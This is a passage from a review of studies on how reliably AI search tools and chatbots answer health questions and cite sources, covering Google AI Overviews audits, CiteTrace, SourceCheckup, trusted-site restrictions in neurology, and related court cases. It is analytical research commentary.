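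The true share of unsupported claims may be even lower. The researchers did not collect the text of social media pages, and about 60% of the unsupported claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages had supported every one of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts were also wrongly marked as unsupported because the cited page had changed by the time the software read it.

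| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Long health questions | Trending searches on all subjects |
| Unit | Paragraph or bullet point | Single fact |
| Pages checked | Those cited for that statement | All those cited in the Overview |
| Judge | HallOumi, a small classifier | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Agreement with people | 81 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Unsupported | 43.3% after correction | 11.0% |

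The share of text that counts as supported depends on whether single facts or whole sentences are checked, because a sentence often contains several facts. "Dupixent is an injection that adults with moderate-to-severe eczema take every two weeks" has at least three. If 89% of single facts are supported and errors are independent, a sentence with two facts is fully supported 79% of the time, and one with four facts 63% of the time. A classifier that requires support for the whole sentence will therefore reject many sentences that are mostly supported.

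Whether a fact counts as supported also depends on which pages it is checked against. Suppose an Overview takes a fact from its third source but links to its first. Xu and colleagues would count that fact as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not, because they wanted to know whether a link supports the statement it is attached to.

It is less clear how much the questions contributed. Agnoli and colleagues point out that the questions in the other audit were much simpler. They also mention a test by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, that the New York Times reported in April 2026. Oumi ran the same classifier on Overviews and found 67% of statements supported, 20 points more than the uncorrected figure for the health questions. But within the Northwestern audit, support rose only to 49.9% for short single messages and 52.2% for the least complex questions. Health was also the best-supported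 subject in the other audit, with 94.8% of claims backed, although that comes from only 74 Overviews. The counting rules therefore look like the larger cause. Running both methods on the same Overviews would settle the question.

The lower figure is a better guide to how much of an Overview has no basis in any of its sources. The higher one is more relevant to someone who clicks the link beside a drug dose and expects to find that dose on the page.

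### What physicians wanted in the answers

An answer can be supported by its sources and still be wrong or incomplete. The HealthBench rubrics measure correctness and completeness more directly. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. For example, a rubric for the Dupixent question might give 8 points for saying that the drug treats moderate-to-severe eczema, 6 for saying that doctors use it when creams have failed and 6 for listing the main side effects, and subtract 8 for calling it a cure. An Overview that included the first two facts but also called the drug a cure would score (8 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20, or 30%.

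With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, including 54.2% on accuracy items but only 21.6% on completeness items. Even on accuracy, 89% of the points they lost were for missing content and only 11% for incorrect statements. The completeness score is harsh, since the physicians wrote their lists for somewhat longer chatbot answers. A summary of fewer than 300 words can't cover a dozen items well, but a patient who reads nothing else still doesn't get the omitted information.

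The errors are fewer but more worrying. For 2,065 questions, the rubric named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the Overviews for those questions, 22.2% made at least one such claim. That is about 460 Overviews, or 13% of the total, but the others may contain errors that the physicians didn't think to list.

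Overviews did best on possible emergencies, where 94.9% of 413 recommended care with the right urgency and about 20 did not. For questions that called for a detailed answer, some grading rubrics listed claims to avoid, and 35.4% of the Overviews graded with those rubrics made such a claim.

A general check for errors missed many of these. Some rubrics include an item for containing no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the 861 Overviews graded on it passed. But of those that passed and whose rubrics also named a specific claim to avoid, 28% contained that claim. Asking a grader whether anything in an answer is wrong seems a much weaker test than asking about the particular mistake a doctor would expect.

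### Why supported answers were no more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and its combined score for accuracy and completeness on the physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. If the cited pages were shaping the answers, one would expect the best-supported Overviews to score highest. Overviews with no links did as well as the rest (40.4% against 39.2%). Source quality was also only weakly related to the score, with a correlation of 0.10 for the HONcode items and −0.05 for the JAMA criteria.

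The researchers offer three explanations. The pages may themselves be out of date or out of line with medical consensus, so a faithful summary would repeat their errors. Gemini, the Google model that writes the Overviews, may draw mostly on its training. Or the software may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it, in which case readers can learn little from the links about where the answer came from.

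The second explanation fits other evidence best. In tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, search results barely changed the Gemini models' scores on ordinary cases, and in the Yale experiment GPT-4o was nearly as accurate when it cited irrelevant passages. The third explanation could also be true, since a model that answers from its training would still need to get links from somewhere. Agnoli and colleagues note that telling the explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's answers to these questions with and without a search.

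The measurements may also be too imprecise to show a connection between support and answer quality. Each Overview had only three or four statements that the classifier could check, so its support rate is a rough estimate, and the classifier's mistakes make it rougher. The rubric score also mostly reflects what an Overview leaves out, which the support rate doesn't measure. An Overview with three well-supported sentences and nothing about side effects would have a high support rate but a low rubric score. Among the short single messages, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that sources don't matter, but a patient can't assume that a well-supported Overview is more accurate.

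### Google's replies and the Munich ruling

In early 2026, the Guardian reported that Overviews were giving misleading health information. According to Android Authority, they listed standard ranges for liver tests without explaining that the numbers vary with age, sex and ethnicity. The Overviews also lost most of their points in the Northwestern audit for omissions. The Guardian also found wrong information about women's cancer tests.

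According to Travel Tomorrow, a Google spokesperson replied that many of the examples came from "incomplete screenshots", and that the Overviews the company had reviewed linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. Both audits lend some support to the claim about sources, but a reputable link does not show that the summary kept the source's details about age and sex.

Google then removed the Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed the removal. Google left Overviews on for health searches in general. It declined to comment on individual removals, and Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* quotes it saying it makes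 "broad improvements" when Overviews miss context. In a later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accused the company of playing down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

A German court considered who is responsible for such errors in a case unrelated to health. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", and that search produced an Overview that described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

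Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that users could follow the links to check it. The judges disagreed because the Overview summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings and, above all, included claims that none of the linked pages made. They therefore treated it as Google's own statement, so Google could not rely on the protections that European law gives to search engines and hosting services. They also held that a company is not excused for making a claim just because users can check it. An Overview reads as a complete answer, and it would be of little use if people had to verify every link. Google, however, could compare an Overview with the pages behind it. Both audits used software to make that kind of comparison on thousands of Overviews.

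Google said in June that it would appeal the German ruling. In Foo's Reuters article *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), a spokesperson says the case is about "specific and narrow errors" and not the way Overviews work in general, and the company maintains that the overwhelming majority of Overviews are accurate.

The judgment protects the reputation of companies, so it does not settle whether a patient could sue over a wrong answer. It also leaves unclear whether Google is liable when an Overview accurately repeats a false page, such as the wellness page on Dupixent, because the judges gave most weight to claims that appeared in no source. In an earlier case in Frankfurt, reported in heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, a group of doctors objected to an Overview's description of a surgical procedure and sought an injunction under competition law. The court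 refused, but according to PPC Land, it also said that an objectively incorrect Overview could unfairly obstruct competitors, particularly when it gives medical information. That would give a clinic grounds to sue over a false Overview, but not a patient who had acted on it.

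## Do chatbots that search the web cite suitable sources and report them faithfully?

Chatbots that search the web do not consistently cite suitable sources or report them faithfully. They usually link to real pages, but the page may not contain the statement, or its publisher may be a poor authority on health. In a 2026 test on many subjects, ten models misreported the page in 31% of citations, and 27% of citations led to an unsuitable kind of source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader means to do. Web search has largely stopped chatbots from inventing sources, but it has done much less to ensure that the sources support the claims and are adequate for the reader's purpose.

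### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions with an automated procedure called SourceCheckup. They explained the steps in an earlier version of the study with five models, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*

The researchers downloaded pages from the Mayo Clinic's website, from UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 then wrote one question from each page. Using new questions reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers.

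Each chatbot gave a short answer with a list of sources, and GPT-4 split the answer into single statements. For example, it split a sentence giving the share of men (28.4%) and women (1.2%) with a certain gene variant who develop disease from excess iron into two statements. The software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 compared each statement with every source in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it, even if the chatbot had cited that source for a different sentence. This lenient rule is close to the one Xu and colleagues used for Google's AI Overviews.

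Doctors checked each step. One doctor found that all 100 sampled questions could be answered from their pages, and that GPT-4 had correctly extracted 330 statements and missed six. Three doctors then judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

In the 2025 version, 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that none of their sources supported. GPT-4o with web search did best, but nearly half of its answers contained an unsupported statement, and about 30% of its statements were unsupported.

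Models without web search did much worse. In the 2024 version, only 40% to 70% of their links opened a valid page. The researchers found copies in the Internet Archive for at most 6.5% of a sample of the dead links, so the models had probably invented most of them. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, a summary of that version, reports that as few as 10% of answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. Models with search no longer invented links, but many of their statements were still unsupported.

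The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that some of its answers were well sourced throughout, while others had several unsupported statements. The 58,000 pairs came from about 5,600 answers, so an average answer produced about ten pairs, for example four statements checked against two or three sources. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 24% of four-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁴), whereas about half of GPT-4o's answers were.

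These models are now old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the earlier version of the study tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. Wu and colleagues also checked only whether a source supported a statement, not whether the source was reliable.

### How CiteTrace scores a citation

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested newer models and also scored whether each source was the right kind for its subject. Their dataset, CiteTrace, starts from 11,200 questions posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities, on subjects from medicine and law to cooking and programming, and chose communities where a good answer needs expertise and companies have a reason to influence the answer.

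Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. The prompt did not specify the number or kind of sources to cite. The models wrote 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations, and 7.2% of the answers had none. Software could read the cited page for 63% of the citations. After removing fragments such as pieces of code, they had 761,495 citations to score.

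GPT-4o mini, the LLM judge, classified each question, page and citation. Each citation then received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

The intent score measures whether a page's purpose fits the type of question. For a factual question, a page that exists to sell something scores 1 and a neutral reference page scores 5. The herbal cream advertisement would therefore fail for "Can dupixent treat eczema?" even if everything on it were true.

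The score for suitability depends on the page's subject and on who published it. These are three of the ten rows in the table that Seo and colleagues used:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

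"Official body" includes government agencies, nonprofit organisations and universities. Ten medical professionals or researchers gave their own ratings for the medical row, and these differed from the row's scores by 0.35 points on average. The judge chooses the row by the subject of the cited page, not the subject of the question. A skincare blog therefore scores 4 if filed under everyday life and 1 if filed under medicine. The score also measures only the type of publisher, so an outdated hospital leaflet would get a 5.

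The score for fidelity compares the citing text with the page:

| Label | What the judge found | Score | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 5 | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The claim is stronger or broader than on the page | 4 | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page concludes the opposite | 3 | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but in another context | 2 | 6.1% |
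| Fabricated | The page does not contain the claim | 1 | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues describe 30.6% of citations as distorting their sources, counting only those with the two lowest labels. In most of these cases, the claim was missing from the page. This cut-off is too lenient for medicine because amplified and contradicted claims pass. For example, "Dupixent cures eczema", with a link to the official information, would probably count as amplified and pass. If only supported citations passed, the failure rate would be 38.8%.

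Of all citations, 27.1% failed on suitability. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of citations, companies 21.1%, official bodies 17.5% and research papers 8.8%. Only 5.1% of citations failed on intent. Based on the published overlaps, a little over half failed on at least one of the three scores.

### The trade-off between suitability and fidelity

The models that chose the most suitable sources tended to report them least faithfully. For each model, the table shows the share of citations that failed on each score, the shares that led to official bodies and to blogs or social media, and the share of answers with at least one failure.

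| Model | Unfaithful | Unsuitable | Official | Blogs and social media | Answers with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 94.0% |
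| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies, more than three times Claude Haiku's share, but its cited pages failed to support the text more than three times as often as Haiku's. A patient who judged the two answers by their links would probably still prefer GPT-5's.

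The figures in the last column look alarming mainly because answers contain many citations. Claude Sonnet gave nearly 13 per answer, so even a low failure rate per citation left most answers with at least one failed citation, which doesn't by itself make an answer wrong.

Part of the trade-off may come from how the researchers collected the citing text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each source marker. For Anthropic and Google, they used text blocks that the companies' software returned with the links. Anthropic's blocks came from a field called "cited_text". If that field holds words copied from the page instead of the chatbot's own sentence, it will match the page almost automatically, and Claude's fidelity will look much better than it was. In the one Claude example that Seo and colleagues print, the text matches the page nearly word for word.

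The pattern doesn't depend on Claude alone, however. The researchers collected text in the same way from six models made by OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity. Of these, the two Perplexity models were the most faithful and had the least suitable sources. But six models from three companies is a small sample, and the data don't show that improving one score must worsen the other. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, did worse than Claude Haiku on both.

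### What it means that the provider explains most of the variance

Seo and colleagues report that the provider, the company behind the model, accounts for 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality. To get these figures, they divided the differences between the ten models' average scores into two parts:

provider's share = differences between companies ÷ (differences between companies + differences between models of the same company)

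Differences between companies account for most of the variation among models. Using sums of squares to measure spread, the share is 44,370 ÷ (44,370 + 1,823), or 96%, for suitability and 152,431 ÷ (152,431 + 20,222), or 88%, for fidelity. Models from the same company therefore tend to score similarly on both.

Knowing the company is not enough to predict whether a citation is good, because the formula leaves out the differences between citations by the same model, which are much larger than the differences between models. The researchers estimate that the choice of model explains about 4% of the variation in suitability and 9% of the variation in fidelity. Choosing another chatbot changes the odds of a good citation, but every chatbot still produces both good and bad ones.

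Seo and colleagues think the likely cause is the search system that each company's models share. Comparisons between models from the same company support this explanation for the choice of sources. The larger model in a pair was seldom much better than the smaller one, although GPT-5 had fewer unsuitable sources than GPT-5 mini. Perplexity's reasoning model had about half the rate of unfaithful citations of its ordinary one (18.0% against 34.1%), but a similar share of unsuitable sources. Reasoning seems to have helped the model report its sources more faithfully but not find better ones. In xAI's two models, reasoning made little difference to either measure.

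But a company also decides how to train its models and what hidden instructions to give them. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of the search from those of the writing, because the companies' systems are closed. They also collected the citing text differently depending on the company, which may have raised the share of differences in fidelity attributed to the provider.

### The medical part of CiteTrace

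The overall figures cover questions about programming, travel and bicycles as well as health. Only 400 of the questions came from the Medical Sciences community, which is intended for health professionals, but 102,686 citations (13.5%) led to pages about medicine. Most of these citations were therefore in answers to questions from other communities, such as those on parenting or scientific scepticism.

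Seo and colleagues don't give a separate rate for medicine. They group it with law and finance, where a bad source can do the most harm, and find that 38.3% of citations to pages on these subjects were unsuitable, compared with 21.1% for all other subjects. Part of that gap comes from the scoring table, in which a page about everyday life, shopping or work can't score below 3 and so can't be rated unsuitable. These subjects make up about a third of the "other" group. Without them, the group's rate would be about 31%, which is still lower than the rate for medicine, law and finance but much closer to it.

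Fidelity varied little between the broad categories of questions, so the overall rate of about 31% may be roughly right for health too. This evidence is weak because the category that includes medical questions also includes physics, chemistry and economics.

In one medical case the researchers describe, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog when asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood. The page supported the statement, but a fitness company's blog is a poor source for medical advice. In another case, Perplexity's Sonar answered a question about probiotics and swimming in dirty water by citing a probiotics seller's blog. The blog contained none of the answer's specific claims, so the citation failed on all three scores.

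In a third case, GPT-5 stated that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled this as fabricated because the figure isn't on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and GPT-5 had calculated the percentage correctly from those numbers. "Fabricated" is too strong a word for this, though having to repeat the calculation is a real drawback for readers who check the source. Some of the other 186,866 citations with that label may be similar.

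All ten models also answered a question about how much vitamin A is in fish oil and reached the same conclusion. None of Claude's six citations was unfaithful, but 80% to 100% of the citations from each Google and Perplexity model were. The samples are tiny, but they show that a patient can't judge the citations from the answer.

### Unreadable pages and a single judge

The software could not read the page for 36.8% of the citations, including 68% of links to forums and 55% of links to blogs and social media, often because the sites block automated access. Seo and colleagues therefore call their failure rates lower bounds. They estimate that including the unread pages would raise the share of unsuitable sources on high-stakes subjects by seven to nine percentage points.

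That is less certain because the software also failed to read a third of links to government and nonprofit sites and 37% of links to academic ones. A quarter of the unread citations led to PDFs or office documents. Official prescribing information and clinical guidelines often come as PDFs, so reading them could lower the unsuitable share. GPT-5 cited PDFs most often (16.8% of its links). Nobody compared the unread pages with the answers, so the fidelity results could be off in either direction. The software also kept only the first 50,000 characters of a page, so a claim from the end of a long review article could look fabricated.

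About 15% of the links from Google's two models led to pages that the software could never reach, compared with 2% to 5% for the other models.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made every classification. Three people labelled 200 samples for each of its five tasks, and its kappa with their majority verdict was between 0.80 and 0.86. On fidelity, it agreed with them on 90.5% of the sample. This is good agreement, but the sample contained extra examples of the rare labels, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy on ordinary citations. A modest error rate can also change the total considerably. When Agnoli and colleagues corrected for their classifier's mistakes, the share of supported statements in AI Overviews rose by almost ten percentage points. Seo and colleagues made no such correction, and advise readers to rely more on the comparisons between models than on the exact percentages.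 Those comparisons are reliable only if GPT-4o mini makes the same kinds of mistakes with every company's text.

### A better search tool or a better model?

If the search system largely determines which sources a chatbot cites, improving the search should help more than improving the model. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *SourceBench*, a benchmark of 100 questions about shopping, general facts, debates and everyday matters, with no separate set on health. They collected 3,996 sources from eight chatbots, Google's ordinary search and three search tools built for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee).

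An LLM judge scored each source from 1 to 5 on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, ownership, author, the website's reputation and clarity of layout. The researchers combined these into a score out of 100, giving extra weight to the first three, which concern the content. They graded only 45 pages by hand to guide and check the judge.

GPT-5 scored highest, at 89.1. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 83.4, Google's search scored 79.9, and Tavily came last with 78.3. GPT-5's pages were slightly less relevant than Google's top five results, but they came from more reputable and accountable publishers. GPT-5 also had the most suitable sources in CiteTrace, although the two studies used different questions, judges and scales.

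For the controlled test, Jin and colleagues connected two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one with reasoning and one without, to either Gensee or Tavily, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the three search tools.

| | Tavily | Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| With reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

The paper concludes that a good search tool can replace reasoning and even do better. It is plausible that the tool can replace reasoning, since changing either the tool or the model raised the score by almost six points. But the claim that it does better rests on a score of 76.0 against 75.8, a difference far too small to mean anything with 100 questions. Combining the better tool with the reasoning model gave no further gain. One author works at GenseeAI, which makes the better-scoring tool.

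In one shopping question that helps explain the result, Tavily returned pages that each covered only one of the buyer's requirements for a laptop. The model without reasoning accepted them, while the reasoning model identified the gap and searched again. A medical equivalent might be searching again for side effects when the first results cover only whether a drug works. But Jin and colleagues scored only the sources, so the test didn't measure whether either model reported them correctly.

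*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 general queries. Of all the websites in the results, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' citations, but the AI engines' sources were no more credible overall than Google's and Bing's.

### The health pages that ChatGPT cites

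Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) studied only health questions in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*. They drew 100 at random from 3,173 that Google's researchers had compiled from search suggestions. On January 11, 2026, they typed each one into ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in a new chat and asked for sources with links, which gave 615 working sources.

| Publisher | Share of sources |
|---|---|
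| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 30.6% |
| Government | 19.3% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% |
| Websites of clinics and practices | 11.9% |
| Wikipedia | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News | 0.8% |

Jacques and colleagues report that 75.7% of the sources came from established institutions, but they count Wikipedia as one. It was the most cited website, just ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, yet CiteTrace gives wikis the lowest score for medical subjects. If Wikipedia, commercial sites and clinics' own websites all count as unsuitable, 35.0% of the sources were unsuitable. That is close to CiteTrace's 38.3% for high-stakes subjects and far above the 8.0% for GPT-5 on all subjects, though the comparison is rough because the two studies sorted publishers differently. The commercial sites include WebMD and those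 of the makers of Tylenol and Benadryl.

The pages often lacked details that health-website checklists include. Of these, 64.7% showed no author, 60.8% listed no references, and 40.7% were undated or from before 2020. However, these details were a poor guide to the type of publisher. A statement that a medical professional had reviewed the page appeared on 71.1% of commercial pages but only 13.4% of government ones. A filter that rewarded such statements would favour commercial sites over government sites.

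These results come from one day, one model and 100 questions, and asking for links may have changed which sources ChatGPT chose. Jacques and colleagues also didn't check whether the pages supported the answers, and OpenAI's models did badly on this in CiteTrace.

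## Does limiting the search to trusted sites make the answers reliable?

Limiting the search to trusted sites makes answers more accurate when those sites contain the answer, but it does not make them reliable. In the main neurology experiment, it raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the best system still fell short on 11% of its answers. The questions came from guidelines published on the permitted sites, so the gain would probably be smaller for ordinary health questions.

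A trusted-site list, or whitelist, names the web domains that the software may search. It takes effect before the relevance filter, so the wellness page about Dupixent would never appear in the results. The software doesn't need to rate the credibility of each page, because a person has already chosen the sites.

### The neurology experiment

In March 2025, Masanneck and three colleagues at University Hospital Düsseldorf tested three models from the AI search company Perplexity on 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). Half the questions asked for facts, and half described a patient to whom the model had to apply several recommendations. Sonar and Sonar-Pro were based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, though Sonar-Pro could take in more text, and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro was based on DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered every question four times using the open web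 and four times using only aan.com and neurology.org, the sites of the academy and its journals. OpenEvidence, which searches only biomedical literature, also answered each question four times, but its answers never varied, presumably because the service had stored them.

This produced 3,640 answers. Two neurologists rated each one as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements. An answer with minor errors in its reasoning still counted as correct if the recommendation was right. "Wrong" included answers that were very incomplete or potentially harmful.

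| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two permitted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| OpenEvidence (own library) | 82.5% | |

Limiting the search to trusted sites raised the average rating by 0.23 for Sonar and by 0.08 for each of the two stronger models, on a scale where wrong is 0, inaccurate is 1 and correct is 2. A rise of 0.08 would result if eight in every hundred answers moved from inaccurate to correct and the number of wrong answers stayed the same. The restriction therefore improved the stronger models' inaccurate answers but removed almost none of their wrong ones. Sonar's share of wrong answers fell by about a third, from 11.7%.

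The restriction also made the answers more consistent. The four answers to a question received different ratings for about a third of the questions with Sonar on the open web, and for 13% with Sonar-Pro on the permitted sites.

All three Perplexity models did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without the restriction. Patients' questions often resemble the cases, since the right answer depends on the person's age, other illnesses and current drugs.

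### What the odds ratios show

Another member of the team sorted the cited sources into professional ones (journals, official guidelines and medical society pages) and nonprofessional ones (news sites, blogs and general health portals). With the basic Sonar model, answers that cited at least one nonprofessional source had half the odds of a higher rating (odds ratio 0.50). Answers that cited a document from the academy or its journals had roughly twice the odds (odds ratio 2.18).

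Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 70% of answers without a nonprofessional source are correct, the odds are 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. Halving those odds gives 1.17, which corresponds to 54% correct. An odds ratio of 2.18 would raise a 50% chance to 69%.

These are associations, because the model chose which sources to cite. If a question is hard and the guidelines barely cover it, the search will return more blogs and the answer is more likely to be wrong, even if the blogs don't cause the error. The comparison between open and restricted search is better evidence of cause, because each model answered the same questions both ways.

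The two kinds of evidence also conflict for the strongest model, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. Its ratings were not significantly linked to the sources it cited, but it gained about as much from the restriction as Sonar-Pro did. The restriction may have helped the model more by leading it to the right guideline than by keeping out bad pages. The model may also have cited good sources so often that too few other answers were left for comparison.

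### When the right site is unknown

The researchers wrote the questions from guidelines that were on the permitted sites. Masanneck acknowledges that this may have contributed to the gain, but gives reasons to think that good sources mattered more than these particular sites. The questions partly paraphrased the guidelines, no system came close to a perfect score, and OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader library.

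The comparison with OpenEvidence weakly supports the idea that the gain from limiting the search to guideline sites came from knowing where the answer was. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, close to the scores of the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web, and only the search limited to the guideline sites did clearly better. But OpenEvidence hasn't disclosed its technical design, so its score may reflect its model as much as its library. Masanneck suggests a fairer test that would keep the American questions but permit only European neurology guidelines.

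A short calculation shows how much depends on choosing the right sites. Let q be the share of questions that the permitted sites can answer, W the accuracy on those questions, and N the accuracy when the permitted sites contain nothing useful. The restricted search does as well as the open web, with accuracy B, when

q = (B − N) ÷ (W − N)

For Sonar-Pro, B is 79.8% and W is 87.7%. Nobody measured N, but if it were 60%, q would be 19.8 ÷ 27.7, or about 71%. A list that covered fewer than 71% of the questions would then make the answers worse. A neurologist with questions about guidelines can easily choose a list that covers enough of them, but someone with an unexplained rash may not know whether to include the sites of dermatologists, allergists or infectious disease specialists.

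Even in this favourable case, 57 of the best system's 520 answers were not fully correct. In the group's earlier study, GPT-4o with direct access to only the relevant guidelines scored one or two points lower than the best restricted systems. Many of the remaining errors therefore probably come from how models apply the guidelines, and limiting the search to trusted sites cannot fix those errors.

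### Letting a model choose the sites

Masanneck proposes a "source selector", a small program that would choose the permitted sites for each question based on its medical field, its type and who is asking. The Düsseldorf team has not tested it, but other researchers have built similar systems.

Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, describe a system that searches a fixed list of medical domains. One model turns each question into three to five search queries, and another combines the top five results, resolves conflicts between them and picks out warnings such as reasons not to take a drug. The system uses this evidence to write a checklist for grading medical answers, not to answer patients. Its checklists covered 50.2% of what physicians had put in their own rubrics for HealthBench, compared with about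 41% for GPT-4o without a search. None of the baseline systems searched the open web, so the comparison can't show how much limiting the search to the list helped.

A model can also restrict the search itself with search operators, commands that many search engines accept in a query. Adding "site:fda.gov" limits the results to the US drug regulator's website, "after:2025" limits them by date, and a minus sign excludes a word. In a search about Dupixent, the site filter would exclude the herbal cream advertisement and the date filter the 2015 leaflet.

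Models seldom use these commands without training, even when the prompt explains them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, therefore trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They call their system WebFilter. Its reward for an answer is

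reward = 0.4 × correct + 0.2 × operators helped + 0.4 × word overlap

A larger model scores the first two as 0 or 1, and the third measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. An answer that scores 0 on all three still gets 0.1 if any of its queries used an operator, which encourages the model to keep trying operators.

Training raised the share of queries with operators from under 10% to over 75%. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. On six sets of general questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, WebFilter scored only 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than DeepResearcher, another system trained to search the web. Compared with the same model trained without the two new rewards, it scored about nine points higher on each of two sets but half a point lower on another. A model can add "site:" to every query without choosing a better site, and rewarding the use of operators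 alone did not raise the score on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that need web searches. That score rose from 65.2% to 74.3% only when Dai and colleagues also rewarded searches that helped.

The questions were about subjects such as film release dates, for which the model searched only the film database IMDb. Dai and colleagues did not test medical questions or plant false pages, so the results can't show that WebFilter would resist medical misinformation. In one example, a search limited to Wikipedia found nothing, so the model searched again with no restriction. This is a sensible way to avoid an empty result, but in a health search it would allow the wellness page back into the results whenever the search found nothing on good sites.

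### OpenEvidence and its evaluations

A closed library restricts the sources further, because the company chooses the documents as well as the publishers. OpenEvidence's library includes PubMed articles and US drug labels. The review article *OpenEvidence* reports that by April 2026 the company had licensing deals with the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane.

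Two larger evaluations from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all three with web search. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026, and 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which systems had written them. The main measure was the win difference:

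win difference = (times preferred − times not preferred) ÷ all comparisons

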